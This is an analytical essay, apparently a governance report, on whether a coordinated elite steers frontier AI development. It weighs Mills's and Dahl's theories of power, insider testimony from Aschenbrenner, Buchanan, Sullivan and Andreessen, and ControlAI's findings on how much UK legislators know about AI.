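# Does a coordinated elite control AI development? The evidence and what it means for governance

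## The claim, the people who make AI decisions, and a test for elite control

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. A single model can write software, analyze documents and hold a conversation. These are frontier models, and the companies that train them are frontier AI companies. Several of these companies say openly that they are working toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments shape the work from outside by funding research, buying the models, licensing exports of computer chips, and deciding whether to write safety rules.

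Because so few firms are involved and so much is at stake, many people suppose that someone must be in charge. In the comforting version of this idea, scientists and officials who understand the technology are watching it closely and will step in if they have to. In a darker version, a circle of billionaires and their friends in government has privately settled AI's course for their own benefit. Some insiders reject both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that no crack team was coming to handle AI.

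The answer affects what people should do about AI. Campaigners who believe in a hidden planner will try to expose, persuade or replace it. If there is no planner, that effort is wasted, and the harder job is to get organizations with no shared plan to act in time.

### Three views of who steers AI

The claim is that no small, informed group steers both government and company policy on AI. Such a group would be a coordinated elite, meaning that its members know of one another, share a plan for AI and can put it into effect. A group must meet all of these conditions to qualify. Ten investors with the same outlook would not qualify if they had never compared notes, nor would a study circle that agreed on everything but whose advice ministers ignored.

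The claim covers governments and companies together. It could still be true if a chief executive had complete control of his own firm, or if a White House adviser drafted every executive order on AI while the companies made their own decisions. In the boldest opposing theory, one group directs AI across the United States, Europe and China. A more modest theory limits the group to Washington and the American companies. This is easier to believe because the group would need fewer members and have fewer secrets to keep.

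People who argue about whether an elite controls AI often confuse three views. On the coordinated-elite view, a group plans AI's course jointly, and its members' companies and offices carry out the plan. On the rival-powers view, a few people hold decisive power over AI through chips, money, models or public office, but they compete and have no common plan. On the dispersed-power view, so many companies, officials, courts, investors and voters have a say that no small group of them could decide AI's course, even if its members agreed. The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) thought power in the United States had been dispersed in this way roughly from Jefferson to Lincoln, when there were many top groups that overlapped only loosely, and no small clique dominated the economy or politics.

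Evidence against a coordinated elite therefore doesn't show that power is widely spread. In a dry town with three wells, the three owners might loathe one another and have no joint plan for the water. Everyone else would still depend on them, and if the three made peace, they could set any price they liked. The town has concentrated power, meaning that few people hold the decisive resources, whether or not the owners act together. It also has fragmentation, meaning that decisions are divided among bodies that do not share a plan, an overseer or the same information.

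The word "elite" is also ambiguous. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) describes an "AI executive elite" of highly influential individuals who shape the funding, development and deployment of AI worldwide. People can fit that description without sharing a plan or even speaking to each other. The encyclopedia article *Social and Political Elites* distinguishes functional elites, who lead particular institutions, from a ruling elite, which exercises power over society as a whole. Every frontier AI company has a functional elite. The dispute is over whether these people, together with their counterparts in government, form a ruling elite.

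### Who can decide what

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power over AI into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and traces how it flows among the public, states, enterprises and AI systems. A simpler list of what each decision-maker can start, stop or delay is more useful for working out who steers AI development.

| Decision-maker | Can start | Can stop | Can delay |
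|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | A training run, a product launch | Their own company's runs and releases | A release, by ordering more tests |
| Company boards | A change of chief executive | A deal or plan that needs their approval | Large spending, by withholding approval |
| Investors | A new company or data center, by paying for it | A firm that cannot find money elsewhere | Expansion, by paying in installments |
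| Chip makers | A customer's growth, by allotting it chips | Their own sales to a customer | Deliveries, by putting others first |
| US president and agencies | Executive orders, federal purchases, testing programs, lawsuits | Chip exports, federal use of a model | Exports and mergers, through licensing and review |
| Congress | New laws, agencies and budgets | State laws, by overriding them; federal programs, by defunding them | Most federal legislation, by not voting on it |
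| US states | Their own AI laws and lawsuits | Some uses of AI within their borders | Data centers, through permits |
| Courts | Nothing until someone sues | Unlawful rules, orders and company practices | Rules and deals, through temporary injunctions |
| European Union | Rules for models on its market | Sales of a model within the EU | European launches, through demands for information |
| China's party-state | National plans, state funding, directives to firms | Public AI services and chip purchases inside China | Launches, through security reviews |

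People can get around most of these powers. A startup that one investor turns down can try another. A company that dislikes a state's law can ask Congress to override it or a court to strike it down. Doing nothing is also a use of power. If Congress never votes on AI, for example, it in effect leaves the matter to others. Mills argued that when people in pivotal positions fail to decide, the failure often has greater consequences than the decisions they do make.

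A coordinated elite would need several of these positions at once. To push a dangerous project through, for example, it would want at least one company head, a supply of chips and a great deal of money. To prevent interference, it would also want the president, enough legislators to block a hostile bill, and either friendly courts or lucky rulings. A quick way to check any particular theory of control is to ask which positions the group holds and what makes the people in them cooperate.

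### Mills's power elite and Dahl's answer

The best-known argument that a small group runs a modern democracy is Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956), about 1950s America. Mills held that corporations, the federal government and the military had grown into hierarchies of unprecedented size, and that the people at the top made the decisions that mattered nationally. Domhoff, a sociologist in the same tradition, lists what united these people in Mills's account in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007): common social backgrounds, similar experience of running large organizations, and a realization that they had interests in common. As evidence, Mills showed that the corporate rich had a disproportionate share of wealth, income and key posts in the executive branch.

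The course text *Sociocultural Systems* summarizes Mills's elite as the product of a social structure that put centralized authority in the hands of people with similar backgrounds and outlooks, not as a conspiracy of evil men. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, reads Mills as saying that the elite made whatever national decisions anyone made but did not control history. Mills's elite is looser than a coordinated elite in the strict sense, since a shared outlook can take the place of a shared plan, so his account is not enough to support a belief in a master plan for AI.

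The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that Mills had not shown even this much. His reply, *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), opens with the remark that a great many people seem to believe that "they" run things. Dahl observed that the belief is appealing partly because its holders can phrase it so that almost nothing could disprove it. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the believer can posit hidden leaders behind them, then another set behind those. Dahl also complained that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had argued that a few business leaders ran Atlanta, had seriously tried to examine an array of specific cases.

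*O elitismo democrático em Robert Dahl* (Valenciano, 2010) summarizes three poor tests for a ruling elite that Dahl warned against. Each is an easy mistake to make about AI. The first confuses a ruling elite with a group that has a high potential for control. Such a group may be able to dominate if it acts together, but it may have little unity. The second treats unequal influence as proof of rule. A billionaire has more sway over AI policy than a nurse does, but that would be true whether or not any group ruled. The third generalizes from one field to the rest. A chip maker with great influence over export rules may have none over state privacy law.

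His own proposal, the ruling-elite test, has three steps:

1. Define the suspected elite clearly enough that anyone can tell who belongs to it.
2. Find a fair sample of key political decisions on which the elite's preferences ran counter to those of any other group that might plausibly be in charge.
3. See whether the elite's preferences regularly prevailed.

The second step matters most because when everybody wants the same outcome, no one can tell from the outcome whose wishes produced it. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, revised 2005), quotes Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby as saying that direct conflict between actors comes closest to an experimental test of their capacity to affect outcomes. The sample must be fair because anyone can list a group's victories and leave out its defeats.

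Dahl went on to study New Haven, Connecticut, in much this way. For each decision he recorded whose proposals had won, whose had failed, and who had vetoed someone else's, then counted the successes and defeats. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl found that different people were most influential in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Domhoff later reanalyzed the New Haven evidence, including Dahl's own interviews, and concluded that landowners and their allies had dominated the city. The method allows either result. Menges (1968), in *Ruling Elite Theories and Research Methods*, describes pluralists, the school to which Dahl belonged, as refusing to make categorical assumptions in advance. Even Lukes, a leading critic, accepts that their approach yields elitist conclusions where a few people do make the decisions. The main objection from Lukes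 and other critics concerns agenda control, the power to keep a question from coming up for decision. Dahl also did not design the test for dictatorships, which limits its use in China.

An invented case shows how the test would work for AI. Suppose a journalist alleges that a "Tuesday Group" steers American AI policy. She names its twelve members at the outset: four heads of frontier AI companies, three investors and five senior officials. This prevents her from adding the winner of each new dispute to the group. A researcher then collects all twelve major federal decisions on AI over two years. He sets aside three because nobody of consequence disagreed about them. On two others, the group's members took opposite sides, which counts against the idea that they share a plan. On the remaining seven, the group was united and others opposed it.

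If the group won six of the seven, and those six covered chip exports, safety testing, military purchases and copyright, the journalist has a strong case. If it won three, all on exports, then it has influence over exports and she has wrongly generalized from one field. Even if the group won six, the president's personal advisers may have wanted the same result every time. The record would then also fit the theory that the advisers rule and the Tuesday Group merely agrees with them. To tell the two theories apart, the researcher needs decisions on which the group and the advisers disagreed, and there may not be any.

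### What each view predicts

Few disputes over AI leave as clear a record as the Tuesday Group's, so judging elite control also requires other kinds of evidence. Domhoff describes three standard methods for studying power. Positional studies examine who holds important posts and how those people are connected, reputational studies collect the names of those whom knowledgeable people consider powerful, and decisional studies examine who wins disputes. He thinks each method can partly make up for the others' weaknesses. For AI, the briefings legislators receive and the companies' own behavior also provide evidence, and the three views lead to different expectations for each kind of evidence.

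| Evidence | If a coordinated elite steers | If a few rivals hold power | If power is widely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider testimony | Some defectors describe the group and its plan | Insiders describe improvisation and surprise at rivals' moves | Insiders describe having to win over many people |
| Briefings | Members share full information; outsiders hear one consistent story | Each company and agency tells its own story, and even senior people have gaps | Legislators can draw on many independent sources |
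| Policy disputes | The same group wins across many subjects | Winners change but come from a short list | Winners change and often include small players |
| Personal ties | Dense ties, which members use to settle differences | Dense ties alongside lawsuits and feuds | Many separate circles with few links |
| Company conduct | Companies divide up the work and change pace together | Companies race, and cooperate only where it pays each of them | Newcomers often overtake leaders, and no single firm matters much |

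Some of these comparisons are stronger tests than others. Personal ties are weak evidence of a plan, because people in a small industry would have many ties even if they were bitter competitors. But those ties do help show whether power is concentrated or dispersed. Poorly briefed legislators are not part of an informed elite, though one could still exist elsewhere.

Denials from insiders also need careful interpretation. In *The Power Elite*, Mills noted that people who listen to those involved in great decisions often conclude that no elite has decisive power. He thought insiders' reports should be considered but were not enough on their own, since people inside an institution may not see how much power it gives them. Their testimony is better evidence about whether a plan exists than about how much power they hold, because a chief executive can easily underrate his own influence but is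 unlikely to take part in a detailed joint plan without noticing.

Disputes and company conduct are the most useful evidence for telling a coordinated elite from a set of rivals, partly because they are expensive to fake. If two firms were secretly partners, spending billions of dollars for one to overtake the other would be an expensive way to hide it. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of coordination than it may seem. For example, every AI company might lobby against the same tax simply because each would have to pay it.

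### Why a negative claim stays open

Research cannot prove that no coordinated elite exists, because a small group could meet rarely and write nothing down. Recent events are especially hard to check. Domhoff points out that researchers can rarely say with confidence who won a government decision until archives open or participants talk. A finding about one period is also weak evidence about the next, because rivals can later reach an agreement.

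Evidence can still make such a group very unlikely. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and then learns four facts, each three times as likely if there is no coordinated elite as if there is one. The odds against such an elite existing rise to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and its probability falls from 50% to about 1.2%. More facts of this kind would lower the probability further, but never to zero. The multiplication works only if the facts are independent. If four former officials all heard the same story from one colleague, their accounts are closer to one fact than to four.

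A determined believer can reply that the group staged everything, including the denials, the lost votes and the lawsuits between companies. Every fact is then as likely with the group as without it, so each multiplier is 1 and the odds never change. As with Dahl's endless series of hidden leaders, the theory survives only because it no longer predicts anything.

Evidence for a coordinated elite could be far more direct. A list of members, a record of what they had agreed and a series of contested decisions that went their way would together overturn the negative claim. Valenciano reads Dahl as saying that anyone who claims a ruling elite exists must identify the group.

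## What insiders say about whether anyone has a plan

People who have worked at frontier AI companies or in the White House are the most likely to know if any group has a plan for AI. Several of them have spoken publicly since 2024, and most say nobody has one. The main exception is the investor Marc Andreessen, who says Biden administration officials described a plan to him in person.

### Aschenbrenner's few hundred people

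In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published a series of essays predicting that people would build superintelligence before 2030. He also expected the US government to have its own AI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028.

In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes losing a childhood belief that heroic scientists, competent soldiers and calm leaders take charge when things get serious. He writes that there is "no crack team coming to handle this." Instead, he found a few people behind the scenes, desperately trying to keep things from falling apart.

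In the same passage where he denied that anyone had a plan, Aschenbrenner claimed that very few people held the power. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming. He believed that he knew, or was one acquaintance away from, everyone who could plausibly run The Project, and that the fate of the world rested on these people for the next few years.

His few hundred people largely know of one another, which would meet one condition for a coordinated elite. Whether they share a plan is less clear than the line about the crack team suggests. Aschenbrenner wrote that the smartest people in the field had converged on a view he called AGI realism, which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual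 work people do.) A group that could carry out this political program would begin to look like an elite with a plan. But he also described the San Francisco debate as polarized between people who feared doom and people who wanted to go faster, and he dismissed both camps. He describes something closer to Mills's shared outlook than to a joint plan.

The figure of a few hundred is a guess, and it counts only people who agreed with Aschenbrenner about how dramatic the next few years would be. A senior official who had studied AI closely but expected slower progress would not count, however much power she had.

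Aschenbrenner also had a stake in the story. He mentions a leveraged bet he made in early 2023 on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which had paid off well. Wider belief in his forecast would help such an investment. Telling readers that everything depends on "you and your buddies and their buddies" also flatters both them and him.

### Officials who expected powerful AI

Ben Buchanan was a senior adviser on AI in the Biden White House. In March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after its term. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought AI would probably transform society before the end of the decade.

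Klein asked why, in that case, the administration had done so little. He pointed out that it had asked companies only for safety data, and that compliance was voluntary. Buchanan replied that he could expect the technology soon and still not have "the 14-point plan of what we need to do," because officials should understand a policy before they adopt it. He defended chip export controls and new bodies such as the AI Safety Institute as early steps. The controls would give the government some room to act, he said, and the new bodies would give the next administration something to build on.

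Buchanan had a record to defend. Some critics thought the administration had done too little, while others, including Andreessen, thought it had tried to take over. Describing its policy as modest and careful answers the second group well but concedes much of the first group's criticism. Officials don't often volunteer that they saw a historic event coming and had no detailed plan for it, which makes the admission easier to believe.

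Jake Sullivan, who held a more senior post as Biden's national security adviser, also described concentrated power without a plan. In January 2025, three days before leaving office, he told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI would require "a new model of relationship" between the government and the companies. He did not say what the model would be, because some of the smartest people he knew were still working on it. According to Axios's summary, he believed AI was in the hands of private companies with the power of nation-states.

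More than six months after leaving office, Sullivan said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that he had met the leaders of all the frontier AI companies, along with skeptics, investors and academics. He still felt "less equipped" to say what to do about threats to humanity's survival than about nearer problems, such as cyberattacks. The host, Nathan Labenz, adds that after the recording Sullivan urged AI safety researchers to describe their worst scenarios in detail, so that people in power would have concrete plans for dealing with them. Sullivan would have had less reason to ask for this if he had known of a finished plan.

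Dean Ball, now a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, served in government more recently. He notes in *About* that he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In his essay "New Sages Unrivalled" he wrote that there is "no plan for how to contend with the era to come." A former official can say this more easily than he can say that he had a plan and it failed. Ball took some comfort from history, since the men who called the Constitutional Convention had little idea, a few weeks beforehand, of what should go into the Constitution. He expected relatives and friends to ask one day whether he could have stopped what was coming, and his answer was that he had done everything he thought prudent and possible.

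Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, suggest that well-placed people may lack a plan because they expect others to handle the problem. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the book's online material from 2025, they report that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally against it.

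Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to intervene, so a story about complacent officials helps their case. The policymakers who agree to meet them aren't a random sample either. But their account offers an explanation that the others don't. Intelligent people with good access might feel no need to make a plan because each of them thinks it is somebody else's job.

When these insiders say there is no plan, they mostly mean a plan for coping with very capable AI. The Biden administration did have aims. Axios reported that its senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies. Governments can push a technology forward for years without deciding what to do when it arrives. The insiders'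 testimony is therefore strong evidence against the idea that experts are ready to step in, but weaker evidence against the idea that a coordinated group is speeding AI up for its own benefit, because such a group might not bother to plan for the consequences.

### Andreessen's account of a plan

Andreessen runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. He has described their meetings with Biden officials at least three times.

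Marc Andreessen gave his first account on Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2024. In Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he calls his meetings with administration officials the most alarming he had ever been in and says the officials "were taking us through their plans." By his account, they said that a small number of large companies would develop AI under complete government control and that there was no point in starting new ones. He also said the officials had described the matter as already finished, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

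In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had talked of wrapping two or three big companies in "a government cocoon." MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, quotes him as saying that the government would protect these companies from competition and dictate what they did.

Andreessen gave the fullest version in a January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, which Mind Matters quotes at length in *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He said that he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, failed to get a meeting with Biden, and instead met "very senior people in the White House." He said he told them the government could not ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, because it was only math and code. According to Andreessen, the officials replied that the government had classified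 entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for math or AI if it had to.

The three versions agree on the main points, but they all come from one man, so they count as one piece of evidence. A report from the time gives some support. Fortune (2024) reported in July 2024, about two months after the trip, that the two investors had named AI, taxes and cryptocurrency as their three main arguments for backing Trump. Andreessen was therefore already voicing concern about AI policy before the election.

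Sullivan, however, told Axios that a conversation he had with Andreessen had a very different tone. He recalled Andreessen arguing that a national security adviser should consider the advantages of the world using AI built on American technology, as well as the dangers, which Sullivan thought was a fair point. He may have been recalling a different conversation from the ones that alarmed Andreessen, in which case both accounts could be accurate.

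When Weiss asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the story, he said, "I don't think it's true," Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed anything like that, and he doubted the administration was competent enough for such a scheme. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the protected companies, so Altman had a reason to deny the story.

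In the same interview, Altman supported safety rules that would affect only OpenAI and a handful of others. If a Biden official had described rules like these, an investor in small companies might have wrongly concluded that the government meant to pick a few winners and supervise them. But that misunderstanding would not explain the remark that there would be no start-ups.

Buchanan brought up the 14-point plan in response to a question in which Klein mentioned Andreessen's criticism. His answer was about planning in general, not the meetings, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the White House had settled the shape of the industry by May 2024. Sullivan said eight months later that people were still working out how the government and the companies should deal with each other, which is also hard to reconcile with that idea.

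In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's account. He added that Biden's AI staff had since gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. His post, as MRC Free Speech America quotes it, named none of them. He posted it two days after Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Sacks was endorsing an ally's story during a political fight, and his post is not a second eyewitness account of the meetings.

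Andreessen had several reasons of his own to tell the story. Heavy regulation could hurt the start-ups his firm funds. He gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political groups, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* in The Free Press, an outlet in which he was a small early investor. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech's Detractors* (2025) reports that he attributes his political change partly to a snub from Biden. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile article, argues that he wanted access and power all along.

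He also told Weiss that "every society in history has been an oligarchy," and he accepted her description of him as someone who had switched to a new oligarchy. A person who believes that small groups always rule may be quicker than others to interpret a loose remark as evidence of a plan.

We can reasonably accept that Andreessen met senior Biden officials in the spring of 2024 and came away alarmed. It is much less certain whether he quoted the officials accurately, and whether they were stating the president's policy or thinking aloud. A memo from the meetings, or confirmation from an official who was there, would be stronger evidence than another retelling.

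In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, another critic of the Biden administration, complained that large AI companies were influencing its AI policy from the inside, through staff whom outside organizations had placed in federal agencies. This was nearly the opposite of Andreessen's view that officials planned to control the companies, though both men expected smaller firms to lose. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports Cruz's charge but cautions that Buchanan's ties to a think tank did not show that its donors had dictated his opinions.

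If Andreessen's account is entirely accurate, some senior officials had a definite plan for the industry, which is closer to a coordinated elite than anything Buchanan or Sullivan described. But they needed a second term to complete it, and Biden's party lost the election. Andreessen, whose start-ups they supposedly wanted to prevent, now advises Trump on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. By February 2026, his firm was regularly the first outside group that top White House officials called about moves affecting AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Under Dahl's test, one defeat does not settle whether a group rules, but failing at its central aim and then losing office counts against the idea that this one did.

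### The limits of testimony

Each of these people saw only part of what was happening. Altman knows what officials said when he was in the room. AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's work for most of his four years as national security adviser. Yudkowsky and Soares were visitors to Washington. None of them is well placed to say whether a planning group exists in Beijing.

Secrecy is a harder problem. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Sullivan organized a simulation of an AI arms race with China in the White House Situation Room in 2022, and the results are still classified. Officials have evidently kept some of their thinking about AI secret. A member of a secret group would have even more reason to keep quiet, so a denial alone is weak evidence.

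An insider's denial is only weak evidence that there is no plan. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a person who knew of a secret plan would deny it nine times out of ten, and that a person who knew of none would always deny it. Each denial is then only 10/9 times as likely without a plan as with one, so it would take eleven independent denials to triple the odds against a plan (10/9 to the eleventh power is about 3.2). Denials from Buchanan and Sullivan would count as fewer than two independent ones, because they served in the same White House and have the same record to defend.

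Details that embarrass the speaker, such as Sullivan's request for concrete plans, are better evidence. Agreement between opponents also strengthens the evidence. Aschenbrenner wants America to lead the way to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it. Buchanan and Ball worked for rival administrations. It is hard to think of a secret plan that all five would want to protect.

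Even honest testimony goes out of date. Aschenbrenner opens his last chapter with the physicist James Chadwick, who realized in the spring of 1941 that an atomic bomb was inevitable and felt he had nobody to talk to about it. Chadwick's report that year helped start the Manhattan Project. If someone had asked him that spring whether the United States had a plan to build a bomb, he might truthfully have said he knew of none, and within two years that answer would have been badly wrong.

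### What later events bore out

By December 2026, some of these statements could be checked. Buchanan's belief that much more capable AI would arrive after Biden left office has held up well. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra, the first it had placed at its "critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

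Aschenbrenner also seems right that there was no crack team, at least in the US government. The Trump administration did not complete its framework for frontier model review, in which the government tests highly capable models before their release, until August 2026. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) describes it as a voluntary procedure under which companies would submit models before releasing them to partners and the public. If a team had been ready in 2024, even a voluntary procedure probably would not have taken another two years.

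In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described everyone leaving the problem to someone else. That description now needs some qualification, because officials have taken on part of the work. Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process," but a company can still decline to take part.

The plan Andreessen described never came into force. Officials may still have intended it, since he said they meant to carry it into a second Biden term. In August 2026, Trump's White House invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large companies to go over the new framework. That is a close relationship between the government and a few firms, but it is far from deciding which companies may exist.

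Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 has until the end of 2028 to come true. The government has become more involved, as he expected. But under the voluntary framework, the companies still build the models and officials examine them before release, whereas the Project he imagined would put the government in charge of building them.

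## How much legislators know about advanced AI

People who briefed British and American legislators in 2024 and 2025 found that many of the legislators knew little about AI. Legislators can summon the heads of AI companies, demand documents from them and pass laws that bind them. They also approve the budgets of government agencies, so if experts in those agencies were quietly monitoring AI, at least some legislators ought to know about it.

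Ignorance is only one reason a legislature might fail to restrain AI companies. Its members may know a fair amount but have learned most of it from the companies or from campaigners. They may also understand the dangers and still be unable to agree on a law. Good briefings can give legislators the knowledge they lack, but a bill still won't pass if party leaders refuse to hold a vote.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

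ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the meetings she held as a ControlAI policy advisor between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone.

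She started with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. That was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She also asked the people she met to introduce her to colleagues.

By her estimate, 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot like ChatGPT for basic tasks, such as help with a speech. In a group of 70, her estimate leaves 10 to 14 who knew more. Their staff were slightly more familiar with AI, but few knew the wider debate about it, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes."

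García Martínez blames a lack of time more than a lack of interest. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent their days on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures had two to four, and some peers had none. Hardly anyone in these offices could spend much time studying AI.

Some parliamentarians also assumed that someone else would deal with any danger. After hearing about the risks, one replied that a company's board would stop an unacceptably risky system because "that is what boards are for!" Yudkowsky and Soares reported similar confidence in the companies among policymakers in Washington.

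At each meeting, ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for the UK government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met supported the campaign.

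García Martínez extends the account to February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She counts 140 first briefings since September 2024, including those in the earlier account. Of these, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. The estimate that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI comes from the first period, so it may not describe Parliament in 2026.

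Two other accounts give later totals. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, covers its work in several countries. lgonza and a co-author, both members of the allied group Torchbearer Community, compare the UK campaign with eight others.

| Period | Meetings | Support for the UK statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians, plus 8 staff-only meetings | 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
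| September 2024 to February 2026 | 140 first briefings in the UK, 14 of them staff-only | Over 100 supporters | García Martínez |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians, in the UK and elsewhere | Over 110 supporters; about 1 in 2 of those briefed | Andrea |
| December 2024 to 5 May 2026 | Over 160 in the UK | 125 supporters; about 48.5% of those briefed | lgonza |

### What the UK figures can support

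García Martínez based her estimate on conversations with parliamentarians her organization, ControlAI, had briefed. She didn't use a questionnaire or compare them with parliamentarians who had not been briefed. ControlAI also has an interest in the result, because it asks donors to pay for more briefings. A stronger study would ask a random sample of legislators factual questions, brief half of them, and then ask the whole group the same questions again.

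The way she found people could have skewed the estimate in either direction. Parliamentarians with an interest in AI probably knew more than their colleagues, but those who accepted a 45-minute introduction to the subject may have known less than those who felt they didn't need one. The estimate also depends on what she, as a campaigner against superintelligence, counted as familiarity with AI, so a peer who had spent years on copyright and AI might have seemed poorly informed in a conversation about extinction.

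Signing the statement is even weaker evidence of understanding. García Martínez used to show parliamentarians the list of scientists and company heads who had warned of extinction, and noticed how much the names impressed them. Trusting a Nobel laureate is often sensible, but a person can do it without understanding the laureate's reasons. Refusing to sign doesn't show ignorance either, since a well-informed MP might think the risk is small.

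The rising success rate has a similar problem. García Martínez says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced their colleagues and more constituents were writing to their MPs. Some later supporters may have signed mainly because people they trusted already had. Others signed without a briefing. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with one politician who had not yet signed, a success rate of 48.5% would account for about 78 supporters. The other 47 or so would have signed without a meeting or before their meeting started.

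lgonza and a co-author compared how quickly campaigns recruited supporters in Parliament. ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months, or about 94 a year, with roughly three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign was the fastest of the four, with 412 MPs in three and a half years, or about 118 a year, but it had a much larger staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion.

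ControlAI was therefore quick for a small campaign with no contacts in Parliament and an issue that few MPs had heard of. Its speed is weak evidence of what its supporters learned. The comparison isn't fully independent, since ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and commented on the draft, as its authors disclose.

The most dependable part of the UK evidence is probably the explanation rather than the percentage, because anyone can check how many staff an MP has and how many subjects they must cover. An office of four people that handles housing complaints, hospital closures and every bill before Parliament is unlikely to include an expert on frontier models.

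Similar stories come from Washington. García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver met with at least five congressional offices, including those of some Judiciary Committee members, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, Mass_Driver met a member of the House who did not know that people cannot simply read off how a large language model works. These are a few anecdotes from another campaigner, and they are weaker evidence about Congress as a whole than García Martínez's estimate is about Parliament.

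### Where legislators get their information

Busy legislators rely on whoever comes to see them for information. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. MPs do not have to disclose such meetings, but ministers do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside the industry in AI meetings with ministers at the UK's technology department. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 of these meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

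*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into common themes. She found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI companies advance American values.

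Leach argues that senators often dropped witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but he said current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

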